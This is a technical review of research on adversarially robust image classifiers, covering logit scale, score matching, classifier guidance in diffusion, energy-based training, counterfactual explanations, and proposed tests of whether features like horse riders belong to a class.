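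Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step, does restrict g. The last layer applies a separate weight vector for each class to the same representation. If the loss depends only on the softmax output, its gradients with respect to these vectors sum to zero across the classes. With plain gradient descent, the loss therefore never changes the sum of the vectors, and weight decay gradually shrinks it towards zero. If the sum reaches zero and the biases also sum to zero, each image's logits average zero.

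That determines g, but it does not make p(x) a good model of photographs. When the logits average zero, Σ_j exp(z_j) is smallest if they are all equal and becomes large if one is far above the rest, so the implied density mostly measures the classifier's confidence. Adversarial training can change which images make the classifier confident, but it does not make confidence a measure of how common an image is.

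Srinivas and Fleuret also warn about the gradient of the loss. Adding a ripple of height 0.01 and frequency 1,000 to the loss changes its value by at most 0.01, but can change its derivative with respect to a pixel by up to 10. A direct penalty on the loss gradient would penalise such a ripple, but even perfect adversarial training would barely do so, because the worst-case loss also changes by at most 0.01.

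### Training the density to match images

To test whether a better density produces more readable gradients, Srinivas and Fleuret added a term for score matching to the training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. The score is the gradient of a log-density, and score matching minimises

average over x of [ trace(∇² log p(x)) + ½‖∇ log p(x)‖² ]

The first term adds up the second derivatives, which are negative at a peak, so minimising it puts training images near peaks of the density. The second term keeps the slope small at those images. Up to a constant, the total equals half the average squared difference between the model's score and the data's score, but it can be computed without knowing the data's score.

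Computing second derivatives is expensive, so they approximated the first term by adding noise v with a small standard deviation σ:

(2/σ²) · average over v of [ z_y(x + v) − z_y(x) ]

In effect, training rewards the network when noise lowers the true class's logit. Because this term uses the logit itself, adding g would change it. They also trained one network with the reverse aim, called anti-score-matching, and another with a gradient-norm penalty. Finally, they generated images by raising logits from random starting points and checked whether an independently trained classifier recognised the intended class:

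| Training | Accuracy on test photographs | Generated images classified as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

In the standard network, noisy versions of photographs had a higher density than the photographs themselves. Adding noise therefore raised the logit, which would explain why optimising the logit produces noise. Networks trained with score matching or the gradient-norm penalty had less of this problem and gave smoother images, though none looked realistic. Their gradient maps also looked clearer and were better at identifying pixels that could be removed without changing the label. The anti-score-matching network did worst.

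These results support a link between the density and readable gradients, but Srinivas and Fleuret were surprised that the gradient-norm penalty, which is not designed to fit the density, did better than score matching. The explanation may be smoothness, which both methods increase. As with the Inception Score, images that fool more than one classifier may also have inflated the results, including the standard network's score of almost 60%. Srinivas and Fleuret suggested that score matching and adversarial training might have similar effects, but did not train a network adversarially to test this. Srinivas and colleagues later compared robust gradients with a diffusion model's score, and their results fit that suggestion.

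### Logit scale as a temperature

Following the gradient leads to a peak, but drawing varied images from a density requires noise. Langevin sampling adds some at every step:

x ← x + (η/2) · α∇z_y(x) + √η · n

where η is the step size and n is fresh Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every pixel value. With small enough steps and a long enough run, this draws images from a density proportional to exp(αz_y(x)).

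α had no effect on noiseless, fixed-length steps up a logit, but here it sets the strength of the class signal relative to the noise. At α = 0 the image wanders at random, and as α grows it stays ever closer to the highest peaks. If an image had one pixel value x and the logit −x²/2, sampling would give values with a standard deviation of 1/√α, so 2 at α = 0.25 and 0.5 at α = 4. The samples become more alike as α rises. They become more recognisable only if the network's peaks are recognisable, which α does not change.

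Anyone who sets the step length and the noise separately also sets α, perhaps without realising. If each step moves by s times the gradient and adds noise with a standard deviation of σ, then matching the formula gives

α = 2s/σ²

With s = 1 and σ = 0.01, α is 20,000. A run with these settings is very close to ordinary gradient ascent, and its images are not samples from the density at α = 1.

### Two ways to scale a classifier's guidance

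In classifier-guided diffusion, the classifier's gradient works against a second model instead of plain noise. At each step, the image follows

∇ log p(x) + s · ∇ log p(y | x)

The diffusion model supplies the first term, the classifier supplies the second, and the factor s sets their relative weight. The objection about g doesn't apply here, because the classifier contributes only a log-probability and p(x) comes from the diffusion model.

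The combined gradient corresponds to p(x) · p(y | x)^s. If two images are equally natural and the classifier gives them target probabilities of 90% and 60%, the first has 1.5 times the density of the second at s = 1 and about 5 times at s = 4. A larger s therefore gives images that fit the class better but vary less. Scaling by s is a practical adjustment rather than an exact rule of probability, because diffusion works through many noise levels, and when s is not 1 the densities at those levels generally don't come from adding noise to a single set of images.

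Multiplying the log-probability by s is different from multiplying the logits by s:

s · log softmax(z)_t = s·z_t − s · log Σ_j exp(z_j)

log softmax(s·z)_t = s·z_t − log Σ_j exp(s·z_j)

The second expression renormalises the probabilities after sharpening them. For the cat photograph, with s = 2, the first method squares the probability of 84.4% to give 71.2%, while the second raises it to 98.0%. Their gradients are

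s · [ ∇z_t − Σ_j p_j(1) ∇z_j ] and s · [ ∇z_t − Σ_j p_j(s) ∇z_j ]

where p_j(s) is the probability of class j after multiplying the logits by s. With three classes, class 2 as the target and s = 10, the multipliers on the three logit gradients are:

| Logits | Log-probability multiplied by 10 | Logits multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0) | (−8.44, 8.86, −0.42) | (−10.00, 10.00, 0.00) |
| (1, 3, 0) | (−1.14, 1.56, −0.42) | almost zero |

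At the start, both methods produce a large classifier gradient. Once the target's logit leads by 2, scaling the log-probability still produces a useful gradient, but scaling the logits has saturated the classifier, so the diffusion model determines the image almost entirely. With two classes, the two methods' gradients point the same way and differ only in length. That difference still affects the image because the diffusion model's term does not shrink with the classifier's.

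### What robust classifiers add to guidance

A classifier used for guidance has to handle images at every noise level. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* describes training one on noisy ImageNet pictures with PGD, using an l2 budget of 0.5 and at most seven steps. The attack stopped as soon as it fooled the classifier, because a full attack on very noisy images would have overwhelmed the network early in training. The resulting classifier guided an existing diffusion model at 128 by 128 pixels. The table compares 50,000 images from each method:

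| Guidance | FID (lower is better) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Standard classifier, s = 0.5 | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Robust classifier, s = 1 | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones. Most of the improvement in FID came from using any classifier at all, and robustness added a little more. A stronger push towards the class would also raise precision and lower recall, so those two columns do not show that the robust gradients were better.

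People compared 200 pairs of images, with both images in each pair made from the same random seed and class name. They modestly preferred the robust classifier's images, choosing them in 40.4% of 5,018 answers and the standard classifier's in 32.4%, with the rest undecided. In a few cases the standard classifier gave better lighting, colour or focus.

The two classifiers worked best at different values of s, which is a good reason not to compare them at the same value. The robust network may have needed a larger s because its logits are smaller, but the experiment did not test this.

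Golan, Ganz and Elad (2024), in *Enhancing Consistency-Based Image Generation via Adversarially-Trained Classification and Energy-Based Discrimination*, made the classifier learn something about p(x) as well. They started with a robust ResNet-50 and trained its logit for each class to be high for real images and low for generated ones, with adversarial changes applied to both. This part of the loss applies a separate sigmoid to the raw logit, so adding g would change the loss, and training therefore restricts g directly.

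They then used projected gradient steps to improve images from consistency models, which are related to diffusion models but faster. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, FID fell by 27.48% for one kind of consistency model and 20.96% for another. The improvement over refining images with a robust classifier alone was 11.2%, which suggests that learning to separate real from generated images adds useful information.

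A model trained only to estimate the score can still do slightly better than an adversarially trained classifier. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* used both on CIFAR-10 to correct images partway through generation by a flow model, which is related to diffusion models. The flow model alone had an FID of 4.34. Five corrections from the classifier lowered it to 3.47, and one correction from the score model lowered it to 3.45. Without adversarial training, the classifier's gradients were unstable, and extra corrections did not reliably help.

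### Joining adversarial and energy-based training

Grathwohl and colleagues trained networks called joint energy-based models to fit the joint density directly. Besides minimising the usual classification loss, training lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images drawn from the network by Langevin sampling. The overall energy of an image is −log Σ_j exp(z_j(x)). Adding g to every logit changes this energy, so the training constrains the part of the logits that cross-entropy ignores.

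Grathwohl and colleagues reported that their model was more robust than a classifier with standard training and that its generated images rivalled those of generative adversarial networks at the time. However, *Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the original model's accuracy under AutoAttack, a strong attack, as only 4.28%.

Jiang and colleagues compared the energies of CIFAR-10 photographs before and after a PGD attack. The average difference was 10.18 for a standard network, 5.93 for the original joint energy-based model and 1.46 for ordinary adversarial training. They therefore designed EB-JDAT, a method that searches for small perturbations that raise an image's energy and trains the network to bring the energy back down. The method also includes the usual energy-based training and a classification loss on the perturbed images.

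| Model on CIFAR-10 | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original joint energy-based model | 92.90% | 4.28% | 38.40 |
| JEM++, a faster and more stable version | 93.73% | 41.06% | 37.12 |
| EB-JDAT, best version | 90.39% | 66.30% | 27.42 |

The best conventional adversarial training method in the comparison reached 55.52% accuracy under AutoAttack and 87.74% on unaltered images. On CIFAR-100, EB-JDAT reached about 35.6% under attack and 68.3% on unaltered images.

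The energy terms probably contribute little to the robustness. When Jiang and colleagues removed them from a version of EB-JDAT, leaving only adversarial training with cross-entropy, accuracy under AutoAttack was 62.96%, well above all the conventional methods. Restoring the terms raised it to 64.61%, so most of the lead must come from something else in the set-up. Jiang and colleagues did not adapt AutoAttack to the defence, and an attack designed for EB-JDAT might lower these figures.

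The same comparison gives much better evidence for the effect on generated images. With cross-entropy alone, FID was 173.53 and training collapsed at epoch 41. Adding the term that aligns the energies of attacked and unaltered images lowered FID to 42.57 and prevented the collapse. Also adding the usual energy-based term lowered FID only slightly further, to 39.67. Adversarial training and density modelling can therefore help each other, although even the best version's FID of 27.42 is much worse than the flow model's 4.34 on the same dataset.

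### Between classification and generation

Modelling images better does not always bring a network closer to human vision. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained 11 joint energy-based models with different balances between classifying images and modelling their density. A weight m sets the balance, from m = 0, which trains only the classifier, to m = 1, which trains only the density. They rescaled the density term so that both terms had a comparable influence on the network's parameters. The weight m is set during training and is unrelated to the logit scale.

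On all six comparisons with people, the best match was at an intermediate m:

| What was compared | Best m |
|---|---|
| Which parts of an image matter for recognition | about 0.3 |
| Judgements of how glossy a surface is | 0.5 |
| Errors on distorted images | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Use of shape when shape and texture conflict | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Similarity between image patches | 0.6 |
| Uncertainty about ambiguous images | about 0.8 |

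This is a fairer test of the training objective than comparing a classifier with an unrelated image generator, because the architecture and training data stay the same. A model trained at m = 1 never learns the class labels, so it was bound to do badly on tests that require them. The more informative result is that adding some density modelling to a pure classifier improved the match on every test.

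Chang Ortega and colleagues ran Langevin sampling on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, following the overall energy rather than any class's logit. They did not use adversarial training or optimise images towards a chosen class. For models with m of at least 0.3, the sampling faded fine texture from the image and made the network more likely to classify the picture by its shape. At m = 0 it had almost no effect. Even without sampling, the best mixed models chose the shape nearly 70% of the time, compared with about 96% for people.

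## Whether the features belong to the class

A network that classifies by shape can still learn the shape of something that appears alongside the class without being part of it. When Helland and VanHoudnos optimised images for "horse", riders appeared in the results. They estimate that about 20% of the horse photographs in CIFAR-10 include a rider. A rider is easy to recognise and is a good clue that a photograph shows a horse.

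### Recognition, reliance and membership

People make three claims about features that appear under targeted optimisation, and each is harder to establish than the one before. Recognition means viewers connect the feature with the target class without being told the target. Reliance means the model uses the feature to classify ordinary photographs, so removing it would lower the class's score. Membership means the feature is part of what makes an image an example of the class, as a mane is for a horse.

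Recognising a feature in these images does not show that the model relies on it to classify ordinary photographs. The rider's appearance suggests that adding rider-like pixels to those particular images raised the horse score, or at least accompanied changes that did. In an ordinary photograph, the horse's head and legs may be enough for the model to classify it. A model can also rely on features that people don't recognise, since Ilyas and colleagues trained a network to classify photographs using perturbations that look like noise to people.

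A feature may not belong to a class even if people recognise it and the classifier relies on it. Suppose that 20% of horse photographs include a rider, along with 1% of the photographs in each of the other nine classes. The 1% is made up, but it must be close to the truth for frogs and ships. Seeing a rider then raises the probability of "horse" from 10% to 69%, while seeing no rider lowers it only to 8%. A classifier trained for accuracy should therefore learn to use riders, even though four out of five horse photographs don't include one.

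Adversarial training doesn't discourage a network from using a rider to recognise what is being ridden. It discourages reliance on patterns that an attacker can add or erase within the perturbation limit, and a change of 8/255 per pixel value can't erase a person. A rider is a useful and robust feature under the definition that Ilyas and colleagues use.

Membership is also the hardest of the three to define. A workable criterion is that a feature belongs to a class if it is part of the object that the label names. By this criterion, a tail belongs to the class "horse" and a rider does not. Checking whether the label would change without the feature would rule out the rider, but it would also wrongly rule out the tail, since a horse whose tail is out of the frame is still a horse.

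Helland and VanHoudnos chose "human-recognizability" over "interpretability" because the latter suggests a model that explains its decisions, and they were not convinced that pictures of gradients explain those decisions.

### Where robust gradients point

The best evidence that robust classifiers respond to the right part of an image comes from *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021), which tested a common assumption behind saliency maps, that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction.

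For each image, they ranked the pixels by the size of the gradient of the predicted class's logit. They then made two new datasets, one that kept only the top k% of pixels in each image and one that kept only the bottom k%, with the rest set to zero. Finally, they trained a new network of the same architecture on each dataset and computed

score(k) = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%

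If the new networks reached 80% and 60%, for example, the score would be 20 points. A random ranking scores zero on average, and a negative score means the ranking is worse than random. Retraining is necessary because a network trained only on whole photographs may fail on mostly blank ones for reasons unrelated to which pixels are missing.

Shah and colleagues tried values of k from 5% to 100% on four datasets, including CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with ten broad classes. Networks trained adversarially against l2 or l-infinity attacks consistently passed the test. Some standard networks also passed, such as small ones trained on photographs of house numbers, but others could fail badly. The findings also held for the gradient of the loss, so they don't depend on the part of the logits that softmax discards.

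This test measures whether the highlighted pixels are useful to a newly trained network. If the two networks learn similar things, as Shah and colleagues assume, it also measures whether the original network relies on those pixels. The test can't distinguish a horse's pixels from its rider's, because both help to predict the label.

BlockMNIST is a dataset built so that the pixels that determine the class are known for certain. Each image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. The signal block contains a handwritten digit that determines the class, and the null block contains a square with two diagonals that is unrelated to the class. Gradients from standard networks highlighted both blocks, while those from l2-robust networks highlighted only the digit.

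Shah and colleagues attribute the standard networks' behaviour to feature leakage, in which the gradient for one image highlights places where the signal appears in other images. If an image has its digit at the bottom, the gradient highlights the top block because other images have the digit there. They prove that this happens in a simplified version of the dataset for very wide networks with one hidden layer.

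The BlockMNIST results are good evidence that robust gradients ignore irrelevant parts of an image. But the null block gives no information about the class, unlike a rider, which is strong evidence for a horse. A version in which the null block appeared mostly with one of the two digits would be closer to the horse problem, and the original result doesn't imply that a robust network would ignore the block in that case.

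### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation of a classifier's decision is a small, meaningful change to the image that would have produced a different answer. The usual way to look for one is to choose a new image x that minimises

distance(x₀, x) + λ · L(x, target)

where x₀ is the original and λ sets how much the target class matters. The same formula also produces adversarial examples, so whether the result means anything to people depends largely on how one measures distance.

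Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, took their distance from a robust ResNet-50. They searched among the outputs of an image generator for a path from the original to an image of the target class. With h_k for the activity in layer k of the robust network and w_k for a weight that corrects for the layer's size, the cost of a path is proportional to

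Σ over steps i, Σ over layers k of w_k ‖h_k(x_{i+1}) − h_k(x_i)‖²

Squaring the steps favours gradual paths. If the robust features have to change by 4 units in total, the squared steps sum to 8 for two steps of 2 and to 16 for one step of 4.

The search starts with a path from the original image to a real example of the target class, such as from a photograph of a cat to one of a dog. The method first adjusts the middle of the path while keeping both ends fixed. It then adds a classification loss and lets the far end move too, repeatedly shortening the path so that it ends at the nearest image that still gets the target label.

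On animal faces, the results had an FID of 8.3, against 12.7 for the best of four earlier methods. Their LPIPS distance from the original was 0.24, against 0.59. These measures partly overlap with the method's own criteria, but the researchers also compared paths made by the same generator with different distances. Pixel distance produced incoherent blends, and distance in a standard ResNet-50 produced fading and sudden changes of class. The robust network's features gave the smoothest transitions, so they seem to capture changes that matter to people better than a standard network's features do.

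Turning a cat into a dog through small steps in robust features mostly changed the animal, which is some evidence that the features belong to the class. But the generator had already learned what cats and dogs look like, and pictures of faces contain little background that could mislead.

The method can also produce explanations that are easy to recognise but miss what the classifier normally uses. Zaher and colleagues were explaining standard classifiers, and used the robust network only to measure distance. If a standard classifier relies mainly on faint texture, this distance steers the search away from the texture and towards a visible change that also alters the label. The explanation then shows one change that is enough to alter the label, but it may leave out the texture.

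### High confidence and the background

If robust classifiers learn correlates of a class as well as its structure, pushing an image to very high confidence might bring out the correlates. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2024) report something like this in *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Debiased High-Confidence Logit Alignment*. They studied inverse adversarial examples, which are images optimised towards their correct class through small changes that lower the loss for that class.

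As the perturbations grew stronger, Grad-CAM heatmaps spread from the object into its surroundings. Zhang and colleagues compare this to identifying a sheep by the grass. They measured the shift on a ten-class subset of ImageNet using intersection over union, the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. In a network trained on inverse adversarial examples, the heatmap's overlap with the background rose markedly, while its overlap with the foreground was no better than in an ordinary adversarially trained network.

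The definition of background weakens this result considerably. Zhang and colleagues count areas of high class activation as foreground and areas of low activation as background, without outlining the object. If the activation in a photograph of a sheep is initially concentrated on the face, the body can count as background. A perturbation that makes the network respond to the whole sheep would then look like a shift to the background. Grad-CAM is also an imperfect guide to what a classifier relies on, since Lerma and Lucas showed that its heatmaps can be changed without changing the classifier's probabilities.

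To remedy this, they blank out the most activated area, compute the logits of what remains, and subtract these from the logits of the inverse adversarial example. If the full image has logits of 5 for sheep and 1 for dog, and the remainder has 2 and 0.5, the corrected logits are 3 and 0.5. Training then pulls the outputs for adversarial examples towards the probabilities given by the corrected logits. Another term in the loss makes the full image's logits less predictable from the background's.

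On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 53.10%, from 52.17% for the earlier method that trains on inverse adversarial examples. The gap between robust accuracy on training and test images fell from 7.92 to 3.51 percentage points. This gap measures overfitting of any kind, though Zhang and colleagues treat it as a measure of spurious correlation. A rider appears about as often in test photographs as in training ones, so a network that relied on riders would do equally well on both, and the gap would not show that reliance.

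*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) addresses the same concern with a learned estimate of the background's influence, based on a copy of each image with the object masked.

High confidence could plausibly bring in the background, which would fit the sky that Santurkar and colleagues saw in place of horses. Robust networks are also most confident about objects on plain backgrounds, though that may be because the objects are easier to see. The heatmaps alone can't establish whether confidence has this effect, and perturbations this small don't show what a long optimisation would produce.

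### How many images a classifier accepts

Optimisation shows one way to reach a high score, and there may be many others that look nothing like the class. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, by Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, tries to measure how varied these images are. For a class c, it defines the network's perceptual manifold as

{ x in [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

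This is the set of all images, natural or not, that the network puts in the class with more than 90% confidence. D is the number of pixel values.

To sample from the set, Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and changed the pixels to raise log p(c | x), clipping them to the valid range, until the confidence passed 90%. They then estimated how many directions the samples varied in. One of their measures is the participation ratio,

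(Σ λ_j)² / Σ λ_j²

where λ_j is the variance of the samples along the j-th principal direction. If the variance is spread equally over four directions, the ratio is 4. If one direction has a variance of 9 and another has 1, it is 100/82, or about 1.2.

Real CIFAR-10 photographs of a single class have a participation ratio of about 10, while the images that a standard network accepts as that class have a ratio of about 3,060, out of a maximum of 3,072. Across 18 networks, the ratio falls as robust accuracy rises, but it is still about 250 for the most robust ones. A second estimate of dimension, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gives about 20 for photographs, at least 500 for the standard network and about 150 for the most robust. On ImageNet, the participation ratio is about 20 for photographs of one class and over 130,000 for the images that a standard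 ResNet-50 accepts.

These figures describe how widely the samples spread and are not literal dimensions. A network's confidence changes continuously with the pixels, so any image above 90% can change slightly in every direction and stay above 90%. The set of images above 90% therefore has all 3,072 dimensions for every network.

The samples themselves are easier to interpret:

| Robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network | What the samples look like | Participation ratio |
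|---|---|---|
| 0% | Noise for every class | About 3,060 |
| 43.21% | Unrecognisable for every class | 1,397 to 3,016 |
| 60.04% | A recognisable dog and horse | 307 and 289 for those classes |
| 71.07% | A recognisable horse, dog and deer | 140, 133 and 80 for those classes |

A very robust network still gives high confidence to many images that people would not recognise. If antlers appear when someone optimises an image for "deer", this doesn't mean the network needs antlers to be confident. Even where the samples looked natural, their main directions of variation matched those of real photographs only slightly better than chance.

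### One threshold for different logit scales

An image can reach a threshold of 90% with a smaller original logit gap when α is larger, so the threshold is not equally strict for every network.

Salvatore and colleagues note that robust networks typically have 60% to 70% confidence on the CIFAR-10 test images they classify correctly, while standard networks often have at least 95%. With two classes, 65% confidence corresponds to a logit gap of 0.62, 90% to 2.20 and 95% to 2.94. The 90% threshold therefore requires about 3.5 times the robust network's typical gap, but only three quarters of the standard network's. An equally demanding threshold for the robust network would be about 61%.

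The comparison does not control for logit scale. It uses a threshold of 90% for every CIFAR-10 network and 80% for every ImageNet network, without recalibrating the logits or trying a range of thresholds. Sampling stops at the threshold, so a network with smaller logits usually has to change the image more. This affects one of the main results, which is that samples end up further from the starting noise for more robust networks. It may also explain part of the difference in appearance, since a longer run leaves less of the original noise.

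The effect on the participation ratio is less clear. For a two-class linear classifier without clipping, every run would stop on the same flat surface, which removes variation in only one direction and leaves a ratio of about 3,071 for any α. With clipping, a demanding threshold pushes many pixel values to 0 or 1. This makes the samples more alike and can lower the ratio. The published numbers are not enough to determine how much of the drop from 3,060 to 250 comes from this clipping effect.

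Scale probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the same paper found similar results for CLIP using cosine similarity, which is unaffected by scale. The samples had to reach a similarity of 0.6 between the image's embedding and the caption's, twice the value that photographs usually reach with a simple caption. They still looked like noise and had a participation ratio of over 135,000.

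Stopping at 90% confidence, as Salvatore and colleagues did, may also make robust networks look worse than they are. Their network with 43.21% robust accuracy came from a fast form of adversarial training that uses a single gradient step, much like the FGSM network from which Helland and VanHoudnos generated a striking image of a dog. Helland and VanHoudnos ran 2,048 steps regardless of confidence. The two networks may differ in other ways, but continuing the runs that stopped at 90% would show whether the extra steps explain the more striking image.

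A fairer comparison would set each network's threshold at the same multiple of its median logit gap on correctly classified photographs. The factor α would then cancel exactly. Repeating the comparison with several multiples would show whether the ranking of networks depends on the multiple chosen.

### Features that several classes share

A feature can belong to a class without distinguishing it from every other class. Wheels are part of an automobile, but trucks have them too. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) studied how much robust networks rely on such shared features.

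For each class i, Wei and colleagues listed how much each entry of the representation contributes to the logit, which is its value times its weight in the last layer,

( R₁(x)·W_{i1}, R₂(x)·W_{i2}, …, R_n(x)·W_{in} )

and averaged this list over attacked test images of the class. They then computed the cosine similarity between the lists for every two classes and added up the positive values. With ten classes the total can't exceed 90. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, it rose and fell along with robust accuracy:

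| Stage of adversarial training | Total similarity | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 16.7 | 36.9% |
| Most robust point | 25.6 | 47.8% |
| End of training | 9.0 | 42.5% |

Wei and colleagues attribute the decline to the training labels. A wheel on an automobile also raises the truck logit, which increases the loss. Once the loss on the training images is low, the easiest way to reduce it further is to rely on features unique to each class. In a simplified three-class model, they show that training with a large enough budget removes the shared features altogether, although keeping them would make the classifier more robust. In one example, the earlier network correctly classified an attacked picture of a car, with a heatmap that covered the roof and wheels. The final network's heatmap had narrowed to the roof, and it misclassified the picture.

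Standard training gave much lower totals, although Wei and colleagues measured these on unaltered images. Multiplying all the logits by α would not change the totals, because cosine similarity does not depend on vector length. Adding the same vector to every class's weights would change the totals but not the probabilities, so comparisons within one training run are safer than comparisons between kinds of training.

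The totals also don't show what the classes share. Automobiles and trucks both have wheels, but they also both appear on roads, and ships and aeroplanes both appear against blue backgrounds. A high similarity could come from the objects or their surroundings.

For targeted optimisation, shared features make the choice of objective matter more. Suppose that wheels raise the automobile and truck logits by 2 each, and that a car's roof raises only the automobile logit, by 1. If truck is the nearest rival, these features improve the three objectives by different amounts:

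| Objective | Wheels | Roof |
|---|---|---|
| Automobile logit | 2 | 1 |
| Automobile logit minus the average of all ten | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Automobile logit minus truck logit | 0 | 1 |

With cross-entropy, a small α makes the objective resemble the second row, and a large α makes it resemble the third. Multiplying the logits after training could therefore remove the wheels from the optimised image, even though the network is the same and wheels belong to automobiles. This prediction comes from made-up numbers, but anyone with a robust CIFAR-10 classifier could test it. Until someone does, a feature's absence from an optimised image is poor evidence that the model doesn't use that feature.

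### When noise comes from real features

The noise that appears when people optimise images against a standard network may also have more to do with the class than it seems. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggest that much of it consists of small fragments of recognisable features. For example, a standard network might respond to the texture of a dog's nose. That texture is part of a dog, but it looks meaningless on its own, and a tiny perturbation can imitate it. Alternatively, the noise might reflect accidental patterns in the dataset that have nothing to do with dogs.

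To find out, they trained a classifier that had only faint patterns to learn from and tested it on images in which only robust features should be useful. They built both sets as Ilyas and colleagues had. For the training set, they perturbed images towards a random class and relabelled them as that class. For the test set, they made images that matched a robust network's representation of the test photographs. If the faint patterns were accidents of the dataset, the classifier should have done no better than chance.

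Perturbing an image can also add a little of the target's robust features, so they trained another classifier as a control. Here every class always had the same wrong target, so that all the dogs might become "cats". Any robust features that this classifier learned from the original images would lead it to the wrong answer. The table gives the range of accuracies for test sets made with robust networks trained at l2 budgets from 1/16 to 1:

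| Dataset | Chance | Random targets | Fixed wrong targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 21.4–23.4% | 11.1–14.3% |
| Nine ImageNet classes | 11.1% | 24.3–31.4% | 21.8–24.4% |

The control's results are only just above chance on CIFAR-10 but about twice chance on ImageNet. The test images may still contain faint patterns, particularly the images made with a network trained at 1/16, which is barely robust. Even so, Springer and colleagues make a reasonable case that some of the patterns in a standard network's noise belong to the class. If they are right, a network can rely on a feature that belongs to the class but that people don't recognise.

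They also found that features from slightly robust networks are more widely shared. A standard ResNet-50 correctly labelled 79.9% of the test images made with a 1/16-robust network, but only 58.3% of those made with another standard network. Targeted adversarial examples also transferred far better to other architectures when they came from a slightly robust network. A feature that appears when someone optimises an image against a robust network is therefore less likely to be a quirk of that network. It could still be a quirk of the dataset, because these networks learned from the same photographs and could all have learned about riders.

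### Tests that separate the claims

The most direct way to test whether a classifier relies on a feature is to remove that feature. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test photographs of horses, so about 200 should include a rider if the proportion is the same as in the whole dataset. One could paint out each rider and, as a control, paint out a patch of background of the same size instead. If removing the rider changes the classifier's label much more often than removing the background, the classifier relies on riders. Counting changed labels is better than comparing logits because networks differ in logit scale.

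One can test whether the network relies on the background by outlining each horse, cutting it out and pasting it into scenes from photographs of ships or frogs. Because pasting leaves visible edges, the results should be compared with those for horses pasted into scenes from other horse photographs. If accuracy falls only in the ship and frog scenes, the network relies on the background. Running the same test before and after raising the network's confidence on an image would show whether the spreading heatmaps in Zhang and colleagues' work reflect such reliance.

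Planting a feature in the training set avoids arguments about what belongs to the class. One could add a yellow triangle to 20% of the horse photographs, train a standard and a robust network, and optimise images for "horse". The triangle is not part of a horse, so if it appears in the optimised images, optimisation has produced a feature that is only correlated with the class. Varying the triangle's contrast would also test the explanation for robust features. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can erase a triangle that differs from its surroundings by 5/255 but not one that differs by 100/255. Robust training should therefore discourage reliance on the faint triangle but leave the bold one as useful for recognising horse photographs as a rider is.

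Testing the optimised images on other models helps show whether the features belong to the class only if those models learned from different data. A useful comparison would be a network trained on photographs of horses without riders. If images with a rider but no clear horse lose much of their horse score on this network, the original network had learned to treat riders as evidence of a horse.

Transfer to people depends on what they are asked. Gaziv and colleagues asked viewers to choose among nine animals, and a rider alone might be enough to make people choose "horse" in such a test. Asking whether the picture contains a horse, and where it is, would come closer to testing whether the features belong to the class. If most viewers choose "horse" but can't point to one, they have recognised something associated with horses rather than a horse.
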